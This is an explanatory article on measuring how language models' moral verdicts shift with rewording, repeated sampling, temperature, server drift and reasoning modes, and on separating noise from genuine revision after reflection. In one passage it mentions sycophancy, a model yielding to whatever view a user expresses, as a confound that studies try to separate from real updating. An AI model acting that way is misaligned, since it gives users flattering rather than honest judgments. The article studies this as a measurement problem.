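# How language models' moral verdicts vary with wording, and when a change after reflection counts as revision

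## What a before-and-after study of moral reflection compares

A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a moral question, the continuation is usually a moral answer, or verdict, such as "permissible" or "the narrator is at fault". Many people now bring everyday moral problems to these models, and a growing number of studies examine whether the verdicts change when the model thinks for longer. These studies collect verdicts without reflection, collect them again with it, and count the differences. But a model can return different verdicts to the same question with no reflection in between, so the count may include changes that reflection didn't cause.

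### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and starts again.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature). Suppose that at temperature 1 a model's next word is "permissible" with probability 60% and "impermissible" with probability 40%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "permissible" rises to 69%. Near zero it approaches 100%, and the model outputs "permissible" almost every time.

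A single verdict is one sample from a model's possible answers, and another verdict may have been almost as likely. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of 28 models, treated each model as a probability distribution over possible actions. It estimated that distribution by sampling ten answers to each version of an ambiguous question at temperature 1.

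Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran three of five models at temperature 0 and reports modest variation between identical calls even there. Anthropic's interface doesn't allow temperature 0 when extended reasoning is on. Temperature 0 also makes a model that gives one verdict a 60% probability look the same as one that gives it 100%.

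A model's prompt is the text it receives. It often consists of a system message with standing instructions, usually from the developer, and a user message with the question. The model's answer depends on both. Scherrer and colleagues put a header before each question with instructions to use only the permitted answers and not to begin with "I cannot". They also cleared the conversation after every question so that no answer could influence the next.

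### From a dilemma to a verdict

One of their examples of an ambiguous question is whether to tell a white lie. A fuller version might run:

> Your friend gave a speech at her sister's wedding. You found it dull. Afterwards she asks you whether it was good. Is it permissible to tell her that it was?

A model that is free to answer in its own way may give three paragraphs of sympathetic advice and no clear verdict, so someone has to decide what verdict the advice implies. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had another language model sort such replies into five categories of blame. When two people sorted a sample that deliberately over-represented ambiguous replies, they agreed with each other on only 66% of it.

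Most researchers avoid this by using a forced choice, in which the prompt lists the allowed answers and the model must pick one. Scherrer and colleagues used three templates. For the wedding speech, the first would label the two actions A and B, and the model would answer with a letter. In the second, the model would repeat its preferred action word for word. In the third, it would answer yes or no to whether it prefers telling the lie to telling the truth. Each template can present the actions in either order, which makes six question forms, each a combination of wording, option order and answer format.

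Other studies use a finer scale. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had models place themselves between two options on a scale from 1 to 7. For most of the models, they did not need to sample answers, because the provider reports the probability the model gives each digit when it answers. These probabilities are not available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they drew 20 answers per question.

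Models sometimes refuse a forced choice or ignore the required format. When this happened, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tried again up to ten times. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, kept refusals and evasions as separate categories and argues that they are no evidence of a model's moral leanings. A model that refuses before reflection and answers "yes" afterwards has changed its behaviour, but it hasn't replaced one moral view with another.

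### Four ways to make a model reflect

A reflection treatment is anything meant to make a model think again. Researchers use four: switching on a reasoning mode, asking for reasons before the verdict, asking the model to reconsider, and having copies of the model discuss the case.

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out some deliberation before the final answer. Madur gave 100 scenarios to five models with the mode off (or, for one model, at its minimum) and then on. The models' weights, the numbers fixed in training, stayed the same. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between a reasoning model and a different, non-reasoning model, since two separate models differ in many other ways. The amount of reasoning with the mode on still differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

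Asking a model to give its reasons first requires no special mode. Samway and colleagues gave models 640 variants of a dilemma about whom a self-driving car should save. In one condition the models reasoned step by step and then decided, and in the other they decided and then explained. The order matters because a model generates each word from the text before it, so its written reasons can affect the verdict only if they come first. Longer text might shift an answer whatever its topic, so *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares moral deliberation with a non-moral task of the same length. Moral deliberation shifted the model's choice more, although the study measured what the model did rather than its verdict on a scenario.

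When researchers ask a model to reconsider, it sees its own earlier answer. Wang and Koch recorded a first judgment, presented the dilemma again with a reminder of that judgment and an argument for a different position, and then recorded a second judgment. The prompt in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly shows the model its initial analysis and an "additional perspective", then asks whether its position is the same, modified or reversed. Other researchers give only a general instruction to improve, without a counterargument. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, call this intrinsic self-correction because the model can use only its internal knowledge.

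Studying reflection through discussion requires the most elaborate setup. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) put two or three copies of the same model into a conversation about a dilemma. Over six rounds, each copy responded to the others, reconsidered "if warranted" and rated how acceptable the proposed act was, again from 1 to 7. Each then wrote a private reflection with a final rating. The researchers compared these ratings with those of copies that had worked alone.

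"Before and after" covers two different set-ups. In the first two treatments, the two verdicts usually come from separate conversations and neither really precedes the other, so the phrase means "without and with the treatment". In a request to reconsider, the prompt includes the first verdict when the model generates the second. That reminder alone could make the model more likely to keep its answer or to change it, so Wang and Koch also ran trials with the reminder and no argument.

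### Why researchers run these studies

Developers may train a mistaken moral view into a model without noticing. The main motive for studying moral reflection is the hope that the model could find and drop such a view through its own reasoning, without anyone having to spot it first.

One philosophical account of how such correction might work is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium (1971), in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases, back and forth, until they fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure that language models can run. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to training models, along with its distinction between a first moral intuition and a considered judgment. However, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues from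 behavioural tests and the models' internal states that they lack the moral sensitivity that self-correction would need.

Companies increasingly let several models work together, and Keshmirian and colleagues point out that safety tests on a single model may miss how models judge as a group. Well-grounded updating and sycophancy, the tendency to give way to whatever view a user expresses, would both show up as a changed verdict, and Wang and Koch want to separate them.

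Most moral dilemmas have no answer key. Wang and Koch chose them for that reason, because a position on a dilemma then reflects priorities rather than knowledge of the right answer. But without a key, they can't mark the second answer as researchers studying mathematical reasoning can, which would be the easiest way to tell whether reflection helped or had any effect at all. The evidence has to come from the pattern of the verdicts instead.

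### Ten changes against eight

Suppose a researcher records one verdict from a model on each of 100 scenarios, including the wedding speech, then repeats the test with reasoning switched on and gets a different verdict on 10 of them. This result alone does not show that reflection led the model to revise its verdicts on a tenth of moral questions.

The researcher then runs the same 100 prompts again with reasoning off, and 8 verdicts differ from the first set. Lightly rewording the prompts also changes 8 verdicts. The flip rate is the share of compared pairs that differ, and for reflection it is 10%. The 8% flip rate from rerunning or rewording the prompts is the noise floor, the variation to expect when nothing morally relevant has changed. Most of the apparent effect of reflection would therefore have appeared without it.

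If a model changes 10 verdicts after reasoning, and an average of 8 between runs without it, the difference is compatible with reasoning having no effect. Suppose the model is certain about 84 of the scenarios and each verdict on the other 16 is a coin toss. Two runs will then differ on 8 scenarios on average, but they will differ on 10 or more about 23% of the time.

A flip rate at the noise floor can be compatible with a large effect of reasoning. Suppose a model is evenly split on 16 scenarios, and reasoning settles all of them firmly on "permissible". About half of the first-round verdicts were already "permissible", so the expected number of flips is 8, the same as if reasoning had no effect. The flip rate would equal the noise floor even though the model's probabilities had moved on all 16 scenarios.

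The direction of the flips would reveal the change, since they would all go from "impermissible" to "permissible", whereas random flips would go both ways about equally. The researcher could do better by running every scenario many times in each condition and comparing the share of each verdict. The aim is to measure the model's stance, its underlying lean on a scenario, which researchers estimate by averaging over a balanced set of question forms. Revision is a change of stance caused by reflection, and a shift in the shares is not enough to show it.

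Madur's results are fairly close to the toy case. Across three identical runs, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Between modes, the majority verdict changed on 1% to 9% of scenarios. These ranges aren't directly comparable because the first counts a scenario if any of its three runs differs from the others, while the second takes a majority vote in each mode before comparing, which filters out most cases where a single run differs. A fair estimate of the noise in the second range has to compare majority verdicts too, using separate sets of runs in the same mode.

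### The layers of variation

"Asked again or reworded" combines several sources of variation that researchers can measure separately. The wedding speech shows how they differ.

| What changes between two runs | Example with the wedding speech | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The identical prompt, run again | Repeat variation |
| The wording, with the question and every relevant fact kept | "Your friend spoke at her sister's wedding, and you thought the speech was dull" | Paraphrase |
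| How the prompt presents the same facts or question | An outsider tells the story, or the question becomes "Is it wrong to tell her that it was?" | Framing |
| The order, labels or words of the answers | "Impermissible" comes first, or A and B replace the words | Response-form bias, if the model favours a position, label or word whatever its content |
| The instructions around the scenario | The same instructions move from the user message to the system message | Protocol |

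Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same version of GPT-4o, with the same settings, on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "Yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. If researchers collect the "before" answers in one week and the "after" answers in another, they could mistake a drift like this for an effect of reflection.

A reworded prompt is also a new run, so the flip rate between two wordings includes some of the variation that comes from repeating the same prompt. A reflection treatment normally changes the protocol too, and sometimes the protocol change is the whole treatment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the explanation ahead of the verdict and counted the flips as instability, a sign that verdicts depend on how the task is set up. Samway and colleagues made essentially the same change to study how models reason before they decide. In such cases, we can't tell from the flip alone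 whether it is noise or the result of thinking.

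## Variation when the identical prompt is run again

Researchers get the simplest noise floor by sending the same prompt again in a fresh conversation and counting how often the verdict differs. Most of this variation comes from sampling, so they can use basic probability theory to work out how much to expect.

### How often repeat runs disagree

Suppose a question allows two verdicts and the model gives the less likely one with probability q. Two independent runs then differ with probability 2q(1 − q), since either run can be the one that gives the less likely verdict. A model that gives one verdict nine times out of ten (q = 0.1) will therefore give different verdicts in 18% of pairs of runs. The figure is 42% at q = 0.3 and peaks at 50% when the two verdicts are equally likely.

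Adding a third run makes disagreement more likely. If each run gives the less common answer with probability q, all three agree with probability q³ + (1 − q)³. At least one differs with probability 3q(1 − q), which is 27% at q = 0.1 and 63% at q = 0.3. These figures are 1.5 times those for two runs, although the model is the same, and more runs would raise them further. A claim that a model "disagreed with itself on 27% of questions" therefore means little without the number of runs per question.

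A majority vote over three runs, like Madur's, can still return the model's less likely answer. If a single run gives that answer with probability q, the majority does so with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. This is 2.8% at q = 0.1 but 21.6% at q = 0.3, so voting is much less reliable when the model doesn't lean strongly towards one answer.

| Probability of the less likely answer (q) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
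|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs differ | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| Three runs are not unanimous | 27% | 63% | 75% |
| One new run differs from the majority of three | 12% | 39% | 50% |
| Two separate majorities of three differ | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Over a set of scenarios, the expected flip rate is the average of these probabilities, and very different models can have the same average. In the earlier example, a model that tosses a coin on 16 of 100 scenarios changes an average of 8 verdicts between two runs. A model with a 4.2% chance of giving its less common answer on each scenario would have the same average. Ten runs would distinguish the two, because the first model would give both answers on about 16 scenarios and the second on about 35.

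### Three runs on 2,939 everyday dilemmas

The largest set of repeat runs on everyday moral conflicts comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They chose posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Four models judged each post at temperature 0.4 and chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information to say. Each model judged each original post three times, for a total of 35,268 verdicts across the four models, and then judged 11 altered versions of the post.

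They measured repeat variation in two ways. The first is the share of posts on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same, which they call the noise floor. For the second, they drew 200 posts at random, ran each one 15 times per model and calculated the normalized entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts, which is five, and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all 15 runs agree and 1 if they are spread equally over all five verdicts. A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15, and an even split between two verdicts gives 0.43. Three runs are much worse at distinguishing these cases, since either could easily produce two matching verdicts and a different third.

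| Model | Posts without three identical verdicts | Mean normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 0.157 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order, and the least consistent model's floor is more than three times as high as the most consistent model's. A floor measured on one model therefore can't be used for another.

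A floor measured at one temperature also doesn't apply at another. If the verdict is a single token, a model that gives its minority answer 10% of the time at temperature 0.4 would give it 29% of the time at temperature 1. The share of pairs of runs with different verdicts would rise from 18% to 41%.

The changes between repeat runs also showed no clear direction. Of the 78 changed verdicts that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva list from the 15-run sample, 15 went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 20 went the other way. Chance alone could easily produce a split that uneven.

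### Whether unsteady scenarios flip more

Posts with higher entropy at baseline were also more likely to get a different verdict when their text changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, because an odd verdict in a run used for both would raise both the entropy and the number of flips, creating a correlation by itself. In the body of the paper, they report correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The range in their abstract is higher, 0.37 to 0.71, and they don't explain the difference.

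They also fitted a curve for each model. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of about 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. They explain this increase by saying that the alterations tip ambiguous cases one way or the other.

Variation between identical runs could account for much of the pattern, though. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.4 means a split of about 66 to 34, so two runs of an unaltered post would differ 45% of the time, or somewhat less if the answers are spread over more verdicts. That is in the middle of the predicted range even without any effect from the alteration. At an entropy of 0.05, two identical runs would differ only about 3% of the time, so most of the predicted flips there need another cause. This rough calculation suggests that the steady scenarios provide the clearest evidence of an effect, even though the unsteady ones flip more.

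If a model's verdicts change mostly on hard cases after it reasons, that pattern alone is not evidence of careful thought, because rerunning the identical prompt would also change verdicts mostly on hard cases.

### A floor measured with a different statistic

The noise floor in the table above isn't directly comparable with the flip rates for altered posts. The floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original didn't all give the same verdict. For the flip rates, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the most common verdict in those three runs as the baseline. The 129,156 verdicts on altered posts work out at one run per model and text, so a flip means that one new verdict differed from the baseline.

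When an alteration has no effect, isolated odd answers add three times as much to the floor as to the flip rate. The three baseline runs and the new run are then four draws from the same distribution, so if exactly one of them is an odd answer, it is equally likely to be any of the four. One time in four it is the new run, which counts as a flip. Otherwise it is a baseline run, which adds to the floor but causes no flip, because the new run agrees with the other two baseline runs and they form the majority.

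The gap is smaller when the model is evenly divided. If the four runs split two against two, the baseline runs aren't unanimous and the new run disagrees with their majority, so the post counts towards both figures.

In the two-answer case, the expected flip rate from noise alone is q(1 − q)(1 + 4q(1 − q)). Dividing this by 3q(1 − q) gives (1 + 4q(1 − q)) / 3, which rises from one third when q is close to zero to two thirds when q is 0.5. The like-for-like floor is therefore between one third and two thirds of the published one:

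- GPT-4.1: 1.3% to 2.6%
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 2.1% to 4.1%
- Qwen2.5 72B: 3.3% to 6.5%
- DeepSeek V3: 4.5% to 8.9%

With five possible verdicts, the lower limit still holds, but the upper limit can be higher because three runs may give three different answers. This was rare, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded only 40 scenarios because of it.

The correction matters most for small effects. The paper places the 7% to 8% of verdicts that flipped after trivial edits largely within the noise floor, but on the corrected figures this is true only of DeepSeek V3. A direct measurement would be better than a range, and an easy way to get one would be to run the original post a fourth time and compare that verdict with the majority of the first three.

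### Runs that are days or weeks apart

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model's probabilities stay the same from one run to the next. When people use a model through a company's servers, the probabilities can change even if they request a pinned snapshot, a dated version whose weights should not change.

For example, Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the same prompt on two dates, and its share of "Yes" answers fell from 30.3% (1,000 calls on 5 March 2026) to 14% (100 calls on 14 March). The prompt named the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Sampling is unlikely to explain the fall, because if the true rate had stayed at 30%, a batch of 100 would contain 14 or fewer "Yes" answers less than one time in a thousand. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), whose study Himmelreich was replicating,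 had recorded 41.5% with the same model snapshot and prompt.

The change may have had little to do with the model's stance. Outright refusals rose from 13.7% to 21% between the two dates, and on the second date most replies gave no clear answer. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have altered its safety filters, which operate outside the model's weights, but he can't rule out other changes to its servers. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each response to identify the server configuration. Himmelreich didn't record these fingerprints, and he recommends that other researchers record them.

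Some models give mostly the same answers when a prompt is repeated weeks later. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models on twenty moral dilemmas in hundreds of question forms, all at temperature 1. He later repeated some of the prompts unchanged on three of the models, with reasoning switched off or set to none. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days. These percentages exclude the roughly 20–25% of prompts for which at least one run had no usable answer.

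Luna's lower figure looks like ordinary repeat variation. If its probabilities had been drifting, agreement should have fallen as the time between runs grew, but it was 82.5% after about three days (on only 126 prompts) and 85.7% after about two weeks. About one answer in seven had changed, but the changes cancelled out, and its average stance moved by only 0.0007 on a scale from −1 to +1 (95% interval −0.024 to +0.026).

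Collecting more runs averages out repeat variation but not drift. Himmelreich's rates were stable within each session, so even thousands of calls on one day would not have revealed drift. A noise floor estimated from three runs in the same hour therefore leaves it out. The best protection is to alternate calls with and without reflection, so that any change on the servers affects both conditions about equally.

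Drift can also change which questions a model answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet between two of Huang's rounds of data collection. A before-and-after comparison that dropped the refusals would therefore compare different sets of scenarios.

### Ratings, and what ten runs are worth

How much a model's answers vary between repeated runs depends on how many answers it can choose from. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who need the same scarce treatment, one of whom has damaged their own health, for example by smoking or drinking heavily. The models answered on five-point or seven-point scales whether that patient is responsible for the illness, or for not getting the treatment. The researchers tested models with reasoning on and off where possible, which gave 19 configurations, and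 ran each one ten times per condition at temperature 1.

Hosseini and his co-authors measured how often a configuration gave its own most common rating. The median across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. On the five-point scale, it was 84% for whether patients are responsible for their own behaviour and 68% for whether they are responsible for missing out on treatment. On the seven-point scale the order was reversed, with 63% for behaviour and 73% for whether missing out was the patient's own fault. The researchers describe the models as quite uniform, since random choice would give each rating 20% of the time on the five-point scale and 14% on the seven-point scale.

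The ratings look less steady when the same figures are converted to rates of disagreement between two runs. If a model gives its most common rating 84% of the time, two runs will differ in 27% to 29% of cases. At 63%, they will differ in about half. Many of these differences could be as small as "yes" against "definitely yes", so they aren't comparable to a flip from "permissible" to "impermissible". The prompts also weren't perfectly identical across runs, because later prompts in each session included the model's earlier answers, which could vary between sessions.

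Hosseini and colleagues also caution against counting ten near-identical replies from one model as ten independent observations, because this would overstate statistical significance. Repeat runs give a better estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but almost no evidence about whether a result would hold for other dilemmas or models. Huang made 1.35 million calls but based his confidence intervals on at most 18 dilemmas. Similarly, a study of reflection that runs each of 20 scenarios 100 times has a sample of 20 for drawing conclusions about moral questions in general.

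### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Madur found modest variation even with the temperature set to zero. Rounding in the servers' calculations can differ slightly from call to call, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. A changed token early in a long explanation can then change the text after it. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't prevent drift.

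Huang notes that the interfaces for reasoning models accept only the default temperature. A researcher who runs the "without reasoning" condition at temperature 0 may therefore have to run the "with reasoning" condition at 1, so that both reasoning and temperature differ between the conditions.

Temperature zero hides how uncertain the model is. Suppose a model at temperature 1 would answer "permissible" 52% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. At temperature zero, this shift of four percentage points would reverse the verdict, and every rerun would give the same result. A fall from 95% to 55% would go unnoticed because the verdict would stay the same. The measured noise floor would be close to zero in both cases, so the four-point shift would look like a real change of view.

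Repeat noise may also matter less than the form of the question. Huang had models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 forms that differed in wording and scale. Even at temperature 1, 40% of the repeated combinations of dilemma and form gave the same rating every time. Repeat noise accounted for 9.8% of the variance between the estimates from different forms in the median configuration, and for at most 27.9% in any configuration. The rest came from the forms themselves, so it would remain even if reruns always gave the same answer.

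## Surveys of encoded moral beliefs and how they average over wording

To learn a model's stance, and not just its answer to one prompt, a researcher can ask the question in several forms and average the results. Scherrer and colleagues developed this method for moral questions in their 2023 survey, MoralChoice, and other researchers still use its scenarios and formulas. Its results are mostly of historical interest because they come from 28 models queried in May and June 2023.

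### Two sets of scenarios

Each scenario consists of a short context and two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions are open to objection. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The paper gives the total as 1,767, but the two sets add up to 1,367, the figure also given in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).

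The scenarios test ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". GPT-4 wrote the low-ambiguity set. Three annotators checked each scenario, and the researchers dropped the ones the annotators found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios, had an older OpenAI model write 2,000 more in the same style, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases themselves.

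The annotators recorded which rules each high-ambiguity action breaks, but not whether one action was clearly better. The label "high ambiguity" therefore depends on the researchers' judgment, and some of the scenarios look fairly easy. In one, the choice is whether to expose an employer who sprays crops with a banned pesticide or to stay silent. A model that confidently picks one action there isn't necessarily resolving a real dilemma.

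### From answers to an average

The basic quantity is the action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses a given action when it receives the question in a given form. Many different texts can express the same choice ("A", "(A)", "I would refuse"), so the definition adds up their probabilities. For action a and question form z:

p(a | z) = Σ p(s | z), over every text s that expresses a choice of a

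Nobody can list all these texts, so Scherrer and colleagues used the share of sampled answers that chose each action. They drew five answers per form for the low-ambiguity scenarios and ten for the others. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) instead computes the probability of each MoralChoice action directly from the model's scores.

Scherrer and colleagues left out invalid answers, including refusals. If a form produced no valid answer, they assigned it a likelihood of 0.5. A model that refuses the yes/no template in both orders and always chooses action A in the other four forms would therefore score 83% for A, the same as a model that answers the yes/no forms but chooses each action half the time.

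The marginal action likelihood is the average of the action likelihoods over the question forms:

P(a) = Σ w(z) × p(a | z), over all forms z

The weights w(z) add up to 1 and represent how likely each form is.

### Choosing the weights

To find the "natural" weights, a researcher would have to know how people phrase moral questions to language models. Scherrer and colleagues consider this hard to establish and leave the choice of weights to the analyst. They weighted all six forms equally, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does the same for the three templates.

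If a model always picks whichever action comes first, weighting the two option orders equally gives each action 50%, so the effect of order cancels out. If one order had twice the weight of the other, the same model would appear to prefer one action by 67% to 33%.

No such argument settles how to weight the templates. Suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time when it answers with a letter or repeats the action, but only 30% of the time when it answers yes or no. Equal weights give a marginal likelihood of 70%. It would be 60% if the yes/no template had half of the total weight, and 90% if the researcher left that template out. Scherrer and colleagues call a preference strong if the likelihood is at least 75%, so this model would have a strong preference for A only in the survey without the yes/no template, although its behaviour is the same in all three.

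Researchers who use a single wording are also choosing weights, since they give every other wording a weight of zero. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this, presenting each pair of situations in both orders but with one fixed prompt. A study of reflection also has to use the same weights in both conditions. Otherwise the average could change because the mix of wordings changed, even if the model answered each wording the same way.

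### Splitting uncertainty in two

A marginal likelihood near 50% can mean that a model is unsure however the researcher asks, or that its answer depends on the form. Scherrer and colleagues use entropy to tell these apart. The action entropy of one form is:

H(z) = −Σ p(a | z) log p(a | z), over the two actions

With base-2 logarithms, this is the normalized entropy that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, but with two possible answers instead of five. An 80/20 split gives 0.72. Scherrer and colleagues don't state their base, but they treat an entropy of 0.7 as roughly an 80/20 split, which fits base 2. With natural logarithms, the entropy of two options is always below 0.7.

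Applying the same formula to the averaged probabilities P(a) gives the marginal action entropy, which measures total uncertainty. Calculating the entropy for each question form separately and then averaging gives the average question-form-specific action entropy (QF-E), which measures the model's uncertainty once the form is fixed.

Question-form consistency, or QF-C, measures how similar the answers are from form to form. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

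D(z) = Σ p(a | z) log [p(a | z) / P(a)], over the two actions

D(z) is 0 when form z gives exactly the average probabilities, and it grows as the form's probabilities move further from the average. QF-C is 1 minus the average of D(z) over all the forms, so a model with the same probabilities in every form scores 1.

These quantities fit together exactly. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the average divergence over n forms splits into two parts:

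average D = (1/n) Σ Σ p(a | z) log p(a | z) − (1/n) Σ Σ p(a | z) log P(a)

The first part is minus QF-E. In the second, log P(a) is the same for every form, so averaging p(a | z) over the forms simply gives P(a). What remains is −Σ P(a) log P(a), the marginal action entropy. The average divergence is therefore the marginal entropy minus QF-E, and since it also equals 1 − QF-C:

marginal action entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

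Total uncertainty is the uncertainty within forms plus the divergence between them. This identity holds only if all three quantities use the same logarithm base and the same weights. Scherrer and colleagues allow any weights in the marginal likelihood but define QF-E and QF-C with equal weights, so a researcher who changes the weights in the marginal likelihood must also change them in QF-E and QF-C.

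### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each choose action A half the time across the six question forms. The first picks at random in every form. The second always chooses A in three forms and always chooses B in the other three.

| | Random in every form | A in three forms, B in three |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal action likelihood of A | 50% | 50% |
| Marginal action entropy | 1 | 1 |
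| QF-E (uncertainty within forms) | 1 | 0 |
| QF-C (consistency between forms) | 1 | 0 |
| Two runs of the same form differ | 50% | 0% |
| Runs of two different forms differ | 50% | 60% |

The marginal figures are identical, and the flip rates between different forms are close. Only the variation within a form distinguishes the two models, so the researcher has to run each form more than once or read the model's answer probabilities directly.

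Now suppose that the first model behaves like the second after it reasons. A researcher who used one of the first three forms would see A rise from 50% to 100% and might report that the model had come to favour A. With one of the other three, A would fall to 0%, and the researcher might report the opposite. The model has become more decisive in a direction that depends on the form, so its average stance over all six forms is still 50%.

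QF-C doesn't identify which feature of the question form changes the answer. The second model might choose A whenever A comes first, which would be a position bias (or, in the yes/no template, a tendency to answer yes). It might instead choose A in both orders of one template and in one order of another. Both patterns give a QF-C of 0. Huang separates these causes with a crossed design, in which each feature varies independently of the others.

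### How far to trust a consistency score

A model that picks at random has a true QF-C of 1, but its estimated QF-C tends to be lower because, in a small sample, some forms happen to produce more A answers than others. The expected estimate is about 0.94 with ten answers per form and about 0.86 with five. A small shortfall from 1 can therefore come from sampling alone, though this hardly affects models that rarely vary their answers within a form. The shortfall is larger for the low-ambiguity scenarios, where Scherrer and colleagues drew only five answers per form.

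The researchers also classified a model as certain if its overall QF-E on a set of scenarios was below 0.7, and as consistent if its overall QF-C was above 0.6. The consistency threshold is lenient. If a model chooses A in a scenario 85% of the time when A comes first and 15% of the time when A comes second, its QF-E and QF-C on that scenario are both 0.61, so it would pass as certain and consistent. Yet two runs with the options in opposite orders would give different verdicts about three times out of four.

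By contrast, a model that always chooses A in five forms and B in the sixth has a QF-C of only 0.35, although it leans much more clearly towards A. The divergence is especially large when the model always gives an answer in one form that it rarely gives in the others. It makes more sense to report QF-C alongside the marginal likelihood, and ideally the likelihood for each form, than to use it as a pass mark.

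### What the 2023 models did

On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most of the models gave the commonsense action a high probability. Only GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.1 chose it consistently. The scenarios on which at least seven models strongly preferred the worse action often involved sports or games, for example faking a foul in basketball.

Six small models were much less certain than the others, and the two-part measure separates them into two groups that marginal entropy alone would not distinguish. Three of them, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, were confident within each form, but their answers changed with the order of the options and with the template. The other three, one from Google and two from the BigScience project, gave similar probabilities in every form but were unsure in all of them.

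The three OpenAI models behave like the second model in the table, though less extremely. Scherrer and colleagues find this combination hard to interpret, because such a model seems to hold a definite belief in each question form but a different one when the form changes. They suggest that the models may have seen the letter and repetition templates more often in training than the yes/no template. Most of the 28 models were indeed less certain with the yes/no template. Several also reacted to the option order in every template. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) still found this effect in an untuned base model, whose verdict changed on 14.3% of high-ambiguity pairs when the options were reversed.

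Most models were uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios, as Scherrer and colleagues had expected. Seven were not, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2. These seven had an average marginal entropy of 0.7, and the researchers conclude that they had a clear preference in most cases. The average alone isn't enough to show this, because a model that was evenly split on 70% of the scenarios and certain on the rest would also average 0.7.

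GPT-4, Claude 1.3, Claude Instant 1.1 and PaLM 2 agreed closely on which action to prefer, with every pairwise correlation between their marginal likelihoods at least 0.75. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in the other main group, which consisted of open-source models and two from AI21. The researchers hypothesize that training on human preferences gave the commercial models similar leanings. The survey can't test this, but a shared preference for the first option is an unlikely explanation, because averaging over both orders of the options largely removes it.

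However, the averaging does not cover the wording of the scenario itself, because all six forms repeat the scenario word for word and change only the question and the answer format. If a loaded word in the scenario pushes a model towards one action, it does so in every form, and QF-C will still be high. Scherrer and colleagues list using only three English templates as a limitation and propose generating more rewordings automatically.

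### Scoring the rules behind free answers

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) studied how rewording moral questions affects models' answers. They drew 10,000 questions from an existing collection and had a language model write five paraphrases of each. They used an automatic score to filter out paraphrases that strayed from the original's meaning or copied its wording too closely. Eleven models then answered the resulting 50,000 questions in their own words instead of choosing from fixed options.

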